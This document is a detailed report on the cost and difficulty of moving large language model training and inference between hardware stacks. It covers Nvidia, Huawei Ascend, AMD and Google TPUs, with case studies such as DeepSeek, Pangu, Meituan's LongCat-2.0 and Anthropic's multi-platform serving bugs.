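The Ascend chip's slower link does no harm here, because its arithmetic is slower still and leaves plenty of time for the transfer. In the last row, where all the tokens have to leave the server, the layer's own calculation is too short to cover the traffic, so engineers have to find other work for the chips to do in the meantime. For V3, DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which runs the forward pass of one piece of the batch alongside the backward pass of another, so that each one's traffic overlaps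 with the other's calculation.

DeepSeek tested the V4 scheme on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), a news report on the launch, notes that the company had never before included both in the same hardware validation. Compared with good kernels that keep communication and calculation separate, the scheme was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast in general inference and up to 1.96 times as fast where delays matter most, such as in generating answers for reinforcement learning (post-training by reward). DeepSeek gives one range for both platforms, so the figures don't show whether Ascend gained as much as Nvidia, and they cover only inference. The scheme works on both stacks, but MegaMoE, the kernel DeepSeek released with its report, is written in CUDA. The company has separately released a communication library for Ascend.

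The code is hard to reuse because it specifies which part of the chip moves the data. On the H800, communication takes up some of the streaming multiprocessors that would otherwise calculate, so DeepSeek tuned its V3 kernels to occupy as few as possible. In the V4 kernel, each GPU reads the tokens it needs from other GPUs' memory, since sending a notice after every small write would take too long. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that Huawei's engineers chose the opposite direction for Ascend. When a model generates text, the Vector cores write tokens straight into other chips' memory because the chip's separate copying engine is slow to start. When the model reads a long prompt, that engine handles the bulk transfers and leaves the Vector cores free for small calculations.

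### CloudMatrix 384 and the Unified Bus

CloudMatrix 384 is Huawei's attempt to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them closely. It joins 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 Kunpeng processors through a network called the Unified Bus. The machine fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Each of its 48 servers has eight Ascend chips and seven switch chips. These switch chips connect to a second tier of 112 switch chips in the switch-only racks, which has enough capacity for all the servers to communicate at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that a transfer between servers has less than 3% lower bandwidth than one inside a server and takes less than a microsecond longer.

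Two slower networks link the machine to other CloudMatrix systems and to the rest of the data centre. Blablová and Rahman write that the Unified Bus has less than half of NVLink's bandwidth and that mainstream frameworks support it less well. However, it connects 384 chips at that bandwidth, while NVLink connects eight in an H800 server or 72 in Nvidia's newer Blackwell racks.

Zuo and colleagues measured how long it takes to send 128 tokens per participant to their experts and collect the results. A participant is one Nvidia GPU or one of the two dies in a Huawei Ascend chip.

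| Step | Participants | H800 cluster | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send tokens | 8 | 163 µs, 46 GB/s | 116 µs, 71 GB/s |
| Send tokens | 256 | 194 µs, 39 GB/s | 152 µs, 54 GB/s |
| Collect results | 8 | 318 µs, 46 GB/s | 118 µs, 131 GB/s |
| Collect results | 256 | 360 µs, 40 GB/s | 149 µs, 103 GB/s |

Huawei's machine performs better in every row, but Huawei took the Ascend measurements and compared them with an H800 cluster whose GPUs communicated over InfiniBand rather than NVLink. All the speeds are far below the listed bandwidths, partly because start-up time takes up a larger share of each transfer when batches are this small. Zuo and colleagues attribute the fall from 71 to 54 GB/s to a bottleneck in their current implementation, so better software might recover some of the lost speed.

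CloudMatrix also gains less from overlapping two small batches to hide delay, because it has less delay to hide. The overlap raised the speed of text generation by 5.8 to 9.4%, while the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reported a 35% gain from the same kind of overlap on H100 clusters. A technique can therefore lose much of its value when it is ported, even if the engineers make no mistakes.

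A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute considered a variant of DualPipe for post-training the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on CloudMatrix 384, according to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). Before the team optimized the run, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. Expert traffic made up only 14.5% of that communication, while tensor and data parallelism accounted for 48% and the pipeline for 37%. DualPipe would mainly have hidden the expert traffic, and it would have roughly doubled the memory each chip needed for parameters and gradients. The run already used up to 54.6 of the 64 gigabytes available. The team instead chose a schedule that reduces the bubbles by giving each chip several short stretches of layers. The team also halved the degree of tensor parallelism in the attention layers, from four chips to two.

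Finding a good way to divide the work among chips takes time on any cluster. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how China Telecom and Huawei tuned a 438-billion-parameter model for 4,096 Ascend chips. Engineers used to spend about seven days on each combination of model and cluster, since each memory test took half an hour and each full-scale trial took an hour. A program that estimates memory use and speed in advance cut this to half a day, and its best plan was slightly faster than the experts' (39.97 seconds per step, compared with 40.08). With tools like this, dividing the work is a small part of the porting lag for a model whose kernels already exist.

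### When the same model gives different numbers

After a port, engineers usually train the same model on both stacks and compare the loss curves. The curves never match exactly, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice to 256 still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Real kernels normally add in higher precision, which makes the error much smaller, but two chips that divide a sum into different tiles will still get results that differ in the last digits. They may also approximate exponentials differently.

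Most such differences are harmless. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models, compared a run on Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) with one on other chips. The difference in loss fluctuated around zero, with a mean within 0.001 of it, and the team judged it too small to affect training. A difference that keeps growing, or appears suddenly when engineers switch on a feature, is more likely to come from a bug.

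To find the bug, Liu and colleagues first make sure that both runs use the same data, starting parameters and settings. They then train a tiny model on one chip and add parallelism, chips and parameters until the mismatch appears, and compare intermediate results on the two platforms. If the first loss differs, the fault is in the forward pass. If the mismatch appears only after the first backward pass, they check the gradients and the optimizer. In one project with thousands of chips, the first loss matched but the backward pass didn't. The cause was a framework that applied weight decay, a routine shrinking of the parameters, inconsistently, and not the arithmetic units. The *MindVL* team had to standardize how its programs loaded data before two Ascend training tools produced nearly identical curves.

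Single operations need tests too. Liu and colleagues compare each operation's result with a more precise calculation on an ordinary processor and allow more error for longer sums. For 16-bit numbers, they suggest a tolerance of 0.004 for fewer than 2,000 additions and 0.2 for 200,000. Loosening the tolerance reduces false alarms but can let a real fault through.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to small numerical differences, because a tiny change in a score can send a token to a different expert. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) found numerical disagreements between two programs running on the same kind of chip, the Ascend 910C. During reinforcement learning, one program generated answers from a smaller V4 model and the other trained the model on them. At the 400 token positions where the programs disagreed most, their probabilities for the same token typically differed by a factor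 of 1.8. After the team corrected how the software limited some values and how precisely it stored the numbers that steer tokens to experts, the factor fell to about 1.5 and training stayed stable for 150 updates. The team attributes the remaining difference to the programs adding numbers in different orders, because they divide the model differently.

Very low precision can turn small differences between platforms into failures. *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applied the same 4-bit conversion method, with identical settings, to a model on two platforms. The converted model was stable on an accelerator called the X2000 but unstable on Ascend, probably because of how the Ascend software carried out particular operations. Ascend was reliable at 8 bits.

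Engineers can avoid some of these searches by making a run exactly repeatable. DeepSeek wrote kernels for V4 that always add numbers in the same order, which helps researchers trace a sudden jump in the loss to its cause. It had to replace Nvidia's cuBLAS library, whose result for one token can change with the token's position in a batch. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how ByteDance uses exact repetition to find broken machines. When a loss becomes invalid and standard tests find nothing, every machine runs the same training step, and engineers remove any machine whose output differs by even one bit. This test doesn't work for comparing Nvidia with Ascend, because their outputs differ even when the chips are healthy. Engineers then have to judge how much difference is acceptable, which depends on experience with both stacks.

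### Failures and restarts

In most large runs, one broken chip stops all the others, because they need its results. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FlashRecovery*. Engineers save the model's state at regular intervals, in what they call checkpoints, and restart from the last one. Zhang and colleagues estimate the total time lost as

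F = m(s + t/2) + (d/t)k

where d is the length of the run, m the number of failures, s the time to detect a failure and restart, t the time between checkpoints and k the pause for saving one. On average, a failure destroys half an interval's work, which gives the term t/2. The loss is smallest when t = √(2dk/m).

For a run with Llama 3's length and number of failures, and a 10-second pause for each checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints is about seven and a half minutes. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work then takes 58 hours. Restarts add 233 hours, or 18% of the 54 days, if each takes 30 minutes, but only 19 hours if each takes 150 seconds.

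Recovery software largely determines which of these figures applies. Without a separate monitor, PyTorch can wait up to 30 minutes for a missing chip before it reports a failure. Zhang and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK built a system that checks every process continuously and replaces only the faulty server. It copies the lost state from another data-parallel group, so the run repeats at most one step. In the developers' own tests, it restored training on 4,800 devices in 150 seconds.

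Nvidia clusters don't recover from failures quickly by default either. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which setting up the communication groups again took 1,000 seconds by itself on 2,048 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which studied a 504-GPU B200 cluster for 55 days, found that each failure lost 0.98 hours on average. Reloading took 33 minutes and used only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum read speed. Even with a mature chip platform, the laboratory running the cluster still has to do much of the recovery work.

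The chip's maturity matters more for faults that slow a run without stopping it. During TeleChat3's training, Ascend chips kept entering a power-saving mode because the model used many very short operations, which the firmware treated as idle time. Changing the firmware raised throughput by 25 to 30% on 4,096 chips. Huawei engineers co-wrote the report, and a laboratory without their help might have seen only a low MFU and blamed its kernels or the hardware. Nvidia's longer history with users also helps here.

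### PyTorch with an adapter, or MindSpore

A team that trains on Ascend has to choose between PyTorch with Huawei's plug-in and Huawei's own MindSpore. With PyTorch, it can keep most of its model code and more easily follow new research, much of which comes with PyTorch code. It can also use MindSpeed, which Huawei adapted from Megatron, Nvidia's library for dividing models among chips. Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing work through such adapters as almost frictionless.

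*SLAI T-Rex* reports more difficulty. In its default mode, PyTorch runs operations one by one, and a single training step started 206,503 calculation kernels on the chips the team examined. More than half finished in under 20 microseconds. Many only converted or moved data, so the Vector cores spent most of their time loading and storing. The open-source training recipe reached an MFU of 11.67%. The team raised it to 34.22% by changing the parallelism and memory management and by writing larger kernels that each replace a chain of small ones.

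MindSpore can do some of this merging automatically. Liu and colleagues used it for TeleChat3 and report that one merged sequence, a matrix multiplication followed by a change of shape and number format, ran about 85% faster than the separate operations. That figure covers only one sequence, and nobody in these reports trained the same model with both MindSpore and PyTorch on the same machine. MindSpore's drawback is that a team switching from PyTorch has to rewrite its model and check that every setting still works the same way, and the switch can introduce faults like the one with weight decay.

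A laboratory that wants to adopt foreign techniques soon after publication is probably better off with PyTorch, even if it has to write some merged kernels itself. MindSpore makes more sense for a long training run of a settled design, especially with Huawei's engineers on hand, because the team rewrites its code only once and benefits from any extra speed throughout the run.

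## What moving to another chip costs

A laboratory that switches to another chip has to pay engineers to rewrite and test its code. Some functions don't work at first, others run more slowly than the chip allows, and researchers have to postpone the experiments that need them. The engineers' wages may be the smallest cost. For example, if ten engineers who each cost $200,000 a year spend six months on a port, the laboratory pays $1 million once. A 90-day training run on 4,000 chips at $1 per chip per hour then costs $8.6 million. If weak kernels make the run take 25% longer, they add $2.2 million and delay the model by about three weeks. Both losses recur with every such run until someone improves the kernels.

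Chinese laboratories are also short of chips, so it is hard to tell how much of their difficulty comes from software alone. American companies can buy from Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon without a licence, so their experience is clearer evidence of the software's effect.

### PyTorch on a Google chip

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a framework still works when the chip changes. They tested PyTorch and two Google frameworks, JAX and the older TensorFlow. They took about 65 functions from each, combining the 20 most used with a random sample from each tenth of the rest, ranked by use. They ran each framework's own tests for these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation Google TPU, timing each test three times.

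| Framework | Functions that failed on the GPU | Functions that failed on the TPU | Working functions that were slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Functions that passed only some of their tests count as failures. For PyTorch on the TPU, 17% of functions failed completely and 27% failed partially. Often nobody had written the kernel. In other cases the chip lacked a number format, and this wasn't always visible in the software. For example, a TPU could report 64-bit numbers while storing them in 32 bits. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, with a failure rate of 46% among PyTorch's top 20.

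The JAX row suggests that software caused most of PyTorch's trouble. Google designed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 92% of the JAX functions ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU, so the chip itself was not slow. PyTorch ran on the same chip through a separate add-on library, much like Huawei's plug-in for Ascend.

The slowdowns are harder to interpret than the failures. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that the team could time on both chips, 35 took more than ten times as long on the TPU. A sorting function slowed the most, from 0.157 milliseconds to 948 milliseconds, a factor of about 6,000. A two-dimensional convolution, which is a heavier operation, slowed only from 46 milliseconds to 67. Much of the difference probably comes from start-up work such as compiling the function and copying data to the chip. A one-second start-up delay distorts a very short test but hardly matters in a training run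 that calls the function a million times. Mince and colleagues note that long training jobs may behave differently.

The study used PyTorch 1.12, from 2022, so its percentages no longer describe PyTorch on TPUs. Its comparison of frameworks on one chip is still useful for showing how much it matters whether a framework's developers planned for that chip from the start.

### Five months with an AMD GPU

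Moving to AMD's chips should be much easier than moving to a TPU, since AMD's ROCm platform closely resembles CUDA. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, spent five months testing how well AMD's MI300X trained models for *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*. On paper the MI300X was the better chip, with a peak of 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second compared with 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100.

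In matrix multiplications taken from the training of a Llama model, Nvidia's H100 reached about 720 trillion operations per second, or 73% of its peak. AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion, or 47% of its peak. At 73% of its peak, it would have reached about 950 trillion, so AMD's users were losing roughly a third of the speed they might have expected. In FP8, the H100 reached about 1,280 trillion and the MI300X about 990 trillion.

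AMD got even these results only with a custom software build that one of its senior engineers prepared for the testers. The build took about five hours to compile, while Nvidia's ready-made software installed with one line of code. AMD's public release was even slower. For months, one of two common ways to write a matrix multiplication in PyTorch ran much more slowly than the other on AMD chips because it called an older kernel library. At first, training in FP8 either crashed or ran more slowly than training in 16 bits.

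Both researchers and the engineers doing the port lost time. AMD's library often chose the wrong kernel for a matrix, so users had to run a tuning program, which Nvidia's library didn't require. The program took one to two hours, and users had to rerun it after even small changes to their code. A researcher who wanted to try four versions of a model in a day would have spent four to eight hours waiting for the tuning to finish.

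Less common model designs lost the most performance. Mistral 7B, a small language model, uses a form of attention in which each token looks back only a limited distance. Nvidia's GPUs trained it more than 2.5 times as fast as the MI300X did, even with AMD's custom build. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates kernels for such variants, had worked on Nvidia chips since August 2024 but still didn't fully work on AMD's in late November. The port lagged by at least about three months even though AMD's platform is modelled on CUDA.

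Just before publication, AMD supplied an experimental software build with newer kernels. With it, the MI300X beat both the H100 and the newer H200 in 16-bit training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a shortened version of the 70-billion-parameter one. The chips had not changed, so software must have caused the earlier shortfall on these models. Hardware mattered more when several chips worked together. Any two MI300X chips in a server could exchange data at only 64 GB/s, compared with 450 GB/s for two H100s. In training across two servers, the H100 was 10 to 25% faster.

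### AMD in 2026

In 2024, SemiAnalysis gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. It now gives AMD a great chance, if the company can produce its new machines in volume and give its programmers enough GPUs (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*). SemiAnalysis supports this opinion with regular speed tests. In less than 30 days, software fixes alone made Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, respond up to 18 times as fast on AMD chips. On MiniMax M3, another large Chinese model, AMD has caught up with Nvidia's B200. Almost all of this evidence concerns inference, so it doesn't show whether AMD has also closed the gap in training.

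AMD's remaining difficulty is in making techniques work together. To serve a large mixture-of-experts model cheaply, engineers combine expert parallelism with using separate chips to process prompts and generate text. Open software for Nvidia's GPUs had combined the two methods since early 2024, but AMD first published instructions for doing so in January 2026. AMD therefore lagged by nearly two years on an important technique, although the weaker links between its chips may have reduced the incentive to port it sooner. The first versions also had serious faults. Until March 2026, one combination of settings made DeepSeek-R1 score close to zero on a school mathematics test where it otherwise scored above 95%.

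A shortage of chips can lengthen the porting lag. AMD's programmers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia's have, according to Shan and colleagues, and without machines they can't test their changes automatically. AI coding agents increase the need for chips, because every agent has to run its code on a GPU. Huawei presumably also has to choose between selling its scarce chips and keeping them for its own software teams.

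Making its chips more like Nvidia's also creates work for AMD. Its newest chip, the MI455X, runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's GPUs do, and copies data in much the same way as the H100. That should make Nvidia-style kernels easier to adapt. But AMD's previous chips used groups of 64 and different instructions, so AMD has to rewrite and retest many of its own kernels. PyTorch gained basic support for the MI455X in July 2026, but without automatic tests on the chip and with several of the fastest kernels still missing.

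Customers' orders also indicate how hard it is to switch chips. Microsoft bought AMD's MI300X but skipped the next two chips, a decision Shan and colleagues attribute to poor software and unreliable memory. It has now decided to deploy the MI455X. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has announced that it will deploy two gigawatts of AMD chips. Its head of compute, Tom Brown, said he got the company's internal inference software running on them over a weekend with Claude's help. Getting a program to run is only the first stage of a port, but in 2024 that stage alone could take months on AMD's chips.

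Some of the skill behind AMD's progress is outside the United States. Engineers in Shanghai write many of the most important parts of AMD's software, including the library that moves data between experts in mixture-of-experts models.

### Laboratories that use several stacks

Google writes for its TPUs in JAX from the start, so it doesn't have to port each new idea from CUDA. But it has to maintain its own compiler, framework and kernels, which other companies get from Nvidia. That work can keep failures low, as JAX's results in the 2023 tests show.

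Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and tries to give users the same quality on each. In August and early September 2025 it failed to do so. The company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), attributes the failure to three overlapping faults, two of which occurred only on TPUs.

The most widespread fault was a routing error unrelated to chips. It sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for longer texts, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The first TPU fault began on August 25, when a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

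The other TPU fault came from the XLA compiler and number formats. To choose the next token, the software calculates a probability for each candidate in BF16. But TPUs do this kind of arithmetic in 32 bits, and the compiler could convert some of the operations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the program could then rank different tokens as most likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005. In 32 bits the second is higher, but in BF16 both round to 0.4004, and a program that breaks ties by order will pick the first. In Anthropic's case, this mismatch could remove the most likely token altogether.

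Anthropic's engineers had worked around an early symptom in December 2024. They removed the workaround on August 26, 2025, because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a second bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and models. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for nearly two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32 bits, which made the service slightly less efficient.

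Anthropic's usual evaluations did not catch the problems. Users on different platforms reported different symptoms at different rates, so the engineers struggled to see a common cause. The company has since made its evaluations more sensitive and runs them continuously on the live service. Philipp Schmid, who works at Google DeepMind, publicly wondered whether being able to use three kinds of chip was worth the slower development. He is well informed but works for a competitor, and he offered no measurement.

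Anthropic evidently thinks supporting another stack is worth the effort, because the AMD order gives it a fourth. Its experience is strong evidence that moving between stacks is possible, at least for inference. But the work continues after the port. Whenever Anthropic changes how Claude selects tokens, it has to check the change on every platform, and a mistake can go unnoticed for weeks. A Chinese laboratory that trains on Nvidia chips and serves users on Ascend takes on the same permanent work.

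### Estimates for a move to Ascend

The best-known figures for moving to Huawei's chips are estimates that people in the industry gave to reporters. Most come from one South China Morning Post article, *China's top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips* (August 10, 2026). Other publications have repeated its numbers, including *Nvidia chips*, a digest from the Mexican university observatory Observatorio Global UDLAP, and ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). The Financial Times published an earlier estimate in *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia* (May 2025).

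| Who gave the estimate | What would move | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| An executive at a leading Chinese technology company, 2025 | The company's AI development | About three months of disruption |
| One researcher, 2026 | An established training operation | At least 50% more time and money |
| Industry estimate, 2026 | An open model such as DeepSeek's | A few developers for several weeks to a month |
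| Industry estimate, 2026 | A difficult case, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | About ten engineers for more than half a year |

All four are opinions. Nobody in these reports ran the same project on both stacks and compared the costs. The 50% figure also doesn't separate the time spent rewriting kernels from the time lost to slower chips.

How far a laboratory falls behind depends heavily on whether the 50% applies only to its first project or to every project. A laboratory that normally finishes a new model every six months would finish four in 24 months. If only the first project on Ascend takes nine months, the fourth model arrives after 27 months, and the laboratory stays three months behind. If every project takes nine months, the fourth model arrives after 36 months, and the delay keeps growing. The executive's three months of disruption sounds like a one-time delay. The researcher's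 estimate could be either, though much of the work of a first port, such as basic kernels and test programs, should not need repeating.

The last two rows differ by a factor of twenty. Three developers working for a month amount to a quarter of an engineer-year, while ten engineers working for half a year amount to five. Both summaries say that users of an open model can build on ports that others have already made. For DeepSeek's models, Huawei and many users have done much of the work and shared it, but a company with its own training code and unusual kernels has to do that work itself. ChinaTechNews also says that closed systems are harder because engineers can't see the source code. This explains the gap less well, because it is true for outsiders but not for a company moving its own model.

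The two estimates may also refer to different tasks. Adapting a finished open model to run on Ascend, perhaps with some further training, takes much less work than rebuilding the system that trains a new one from scratch. A month is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a Chinese company needs to start using someone else's published model on Ascend, but a poor guide to how long a leading laboratory would need to move its research there.

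Many companies avoid the larger expense of moving training to another chip. According to the Financial Times report, most planned to keep training on the Nvidia chips they already had and to use Chinese chips for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* reports that DeepSeek ended up with the same division after trying to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is sensible for each company, but Huawei's training software improves more slowly because fewer users find its faults.

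There is also no single Chinese stack yet. Huawei, Cambricon and other chipmakers each have their own software, so a laboratory that buys from several of them may have to port its code several times. In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at the Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads, called the cost of adapting to each company's tools too high. She wants one set of code to run on all domestic chips. The problem she describes is real, though she gave no figure and Moore Threads, as a smaller rival to Huawei, would gain from shared code.

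### Huawei's engineers at the customer's side

Huawei sends engineers to help customers move their training code from CUDA to CANN. The Financial Times report describes this work as extremely slow and often dependent on those engineers, both to find bugs and to raise speed. Blablová and Rahman judged in 2025 that the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented. When a manual doesn't explain an error, a customer needs someone who knows the code, and only Huawei's staff can read the source code for the parts of CANN that the company keeps closed.

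These visits make the cost of a port hard to see. If Huawei supplies ten engineers for six months, the customer may record only its own staff's time and leave out those five engineer-years. Published results from Ascend, such as China Telecom's, can mislead for the same reason if Huawei engineers took part. The 2024 AMD tests had the same weakness. Dozens of AMD engineers fixed problems for Patel and colleagues, who wrote that AMD's results would have been much lower otherwise. Nvidia assigned them one engineer, whom they barely needed.

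Direct help works well for a few large customers but is much harder to extend to hundreds of smaller ones, since an engineer who spends half a year at one company is not available to the rest. The need for visits declines faster when other customers can reuse the fixes. A kernel that Huawei adds to CANN's public library saves every later customer the same work, while one written for a customer's private model helps only that customer.

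## Large training runs on Chinese chips

Since May 2025, Chinese developers have announced several training runs on a thousand or more domestic chips. A run of that size tests every layer of the stack at once, often for weeks, and one missing kernel or unstable link can delay the whole run. Nearly all public information about these runs comes from the developers, Huawei or Chinese state media, which have an interest in making domestic chips look good.

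| Model | Who trained it | Announced | Domestic chips | Total parameters | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | May 2025 | About 6,000 Ascend | 718 billion | All stages |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Huawei and Shenzhen institutes | June 2026 | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | 1.6 trillion | Post-training only |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | More than 50,000, maker not named | 1.6 trillion | All stages |
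| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | November 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910C | 285 billion | All stages |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | December 2026 | Type and number not given | Not given | Pre-training |

### Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE

Huawei's own engineers had the best chance of success, since they know the chips and can read all of CANN's source code. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how they trained a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Even this run relied partly on software published by Nvidia, since it used Megatron together with Huawei's MindSpeed.

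The team chose the model's architecture to suit the Ascend 910B. It fixed the size at roughly 700 billion parameters and narrowed the remaining choices, such as the number of layers and experts, to about 10,000 combinations. A program then predicted how fast each would train and run on the chip. A training step of the finished model took 17.2 seconds, slightly longer than the predicted 15.5.

The winning design has 61 layers, 256 experts, and a width of 7,680 numbers per token, compared with 7,168 in DeepSeek-V3. The extra width helps because Ascend's arithmetic is fast relative to its memory and links. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, so with wider matrices the chip does more arithmetic for each number it moves. The team also made the matrix dimensions multiples of 256 so that the Cube Unit, which multiplies 16-by-16 blocks, still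 works on full blocks after a matrix is split among several chips. For example, splitting 7,680 eight ways gives 960, which is exactly 60 blocks of 16.

An early version of the run used about 4,000 chips, processed 610,000 tokens per second and had an MFU of 18.9%. The final version used about 6,000 chips, processed 1.46 million tokens per second and had an MFU of 30.0%. Throughput per chip rose from roughly 150 tokens per second to 240. Part of the gain came from giving each chip two short stretches of layers, which left the pipeline idle 10.5% of the time, compared with 19% under the ordinary schedule. The engineers also sent tokens between servers first and then sorted them within each server, where the links are faster. The chips didn't improve, so much of the original shortfall must have come from software and how the team had divided the work.

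The 30% figure is hard to compare with other laboratories' figures. The model's published dimensions imply about 39 billion active parameters. By the usual formula, processing 1.46 million tokens per second requires 6 × 39 × 10⁹ × 1.46 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is only about 15% of the peak speed of 6,000 Ascend 910Bs, if each can perform 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Huawei presumably also counted the arithmetic in attention, which the formula omits, and may have used a version of the chip with a lower peak speed.

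Huawei rates the model as comparable to DeepSeek's R1, which was then about four months old. If this self-assessment is even roughly right, Ascend chips could already support training a strong model in early 2025.

### DeepSeek's R2 and V4

DeepSeek itself had less success with the same family of chips. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. Industry insiders blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software, but nobody has published measurements of how much each contributed.

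Huawei designed Pangu for its own chips from the beginning, whereas DeepSeek had presumably spent years fitting its model design and training code to Nvidia's GPUs. If so, DeepSeek's failure is better evidence that switching chips is hard for an established laboratory than that Ascend chips cannot train large models.

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026, and accounts of how it used Ascend chips differ. According to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Reuters reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training, but Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts the company's allocation at about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculates that this many could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but finds no proof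 that they did any of V4's pre-training. As of June 2026, none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, according to Shen (2026) in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Shenzhen

On June 5, 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a team had completed post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, a part of the work that DeepSeek had not shown on Ascend. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) lists the partners as Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data.

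The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. Many developers who fine-tune someone else's model train only a small set of added parameters, because a full update takes far more memory. In a common setup, training takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer's running averages and more precise copy of the parameter. For this model that comes to nearly 26 terabytes, or all the memory of 200 Ascend 910Cs, not counting activations. Just running the model in BF16 takes 3.2 terabytes.

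This is the run from *SLAI T-Rex* whose MFU rose from under 12% to 34%. It shows that Ascend's software can handle the backward pass and the optimizer for one of the largest open models. The run was still much easier than pre-training because the team started with parameters that already worked. Post-training also normally uses a small fraction of the data that pre-training does, so the cluster has to run reliably for less time.

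### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

On June 30, 2026, Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, released a mixture-of-experts model whose training was a much larger test of domestic chips. The model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for an average token, and reports pre-training from scratch on more than 35 trillion tokens. Meituan's announcement that day gave the token count as more than 30 trillion, and the company hasn't explained the difference.

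Meituan has never named the chipmaker. Its model card refers only to "AI ASIC superpods", an ASIC being a chip designed for one kind of work. But Shen reported in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (2026) that the company credited HCCL, Huawei's communication library, with making the training more stable, which points strongly to Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan had been adapting its software to domestic chips since 2023, according to 王 in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*, an article in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn.

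Keeping more than 50,000 accelerators running together may have been harder than making each one fast. A cluster of 50,000 chips would stop about every 55 minutes if it had the same failure rate per chip as Meta's Llama 3 run. Meituan reports that it never had to roll the model back to an earlier state and saw no unrecoverable jumps in the loss. Some machines may still have broken, but the software replaced them without lasting damage to the model.

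In the release covered by *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), Meituan attributes this to automatic recovery, better handling of HCCL errors and the ability to add or remove chips during the run. It says these together cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%, and that it also improved MFU by a factor of 1.5. Meituan gives no starting value for either figure, so the cluster could still have failed more often, or run less efficiently, than an Nvidia cluster of the same size.

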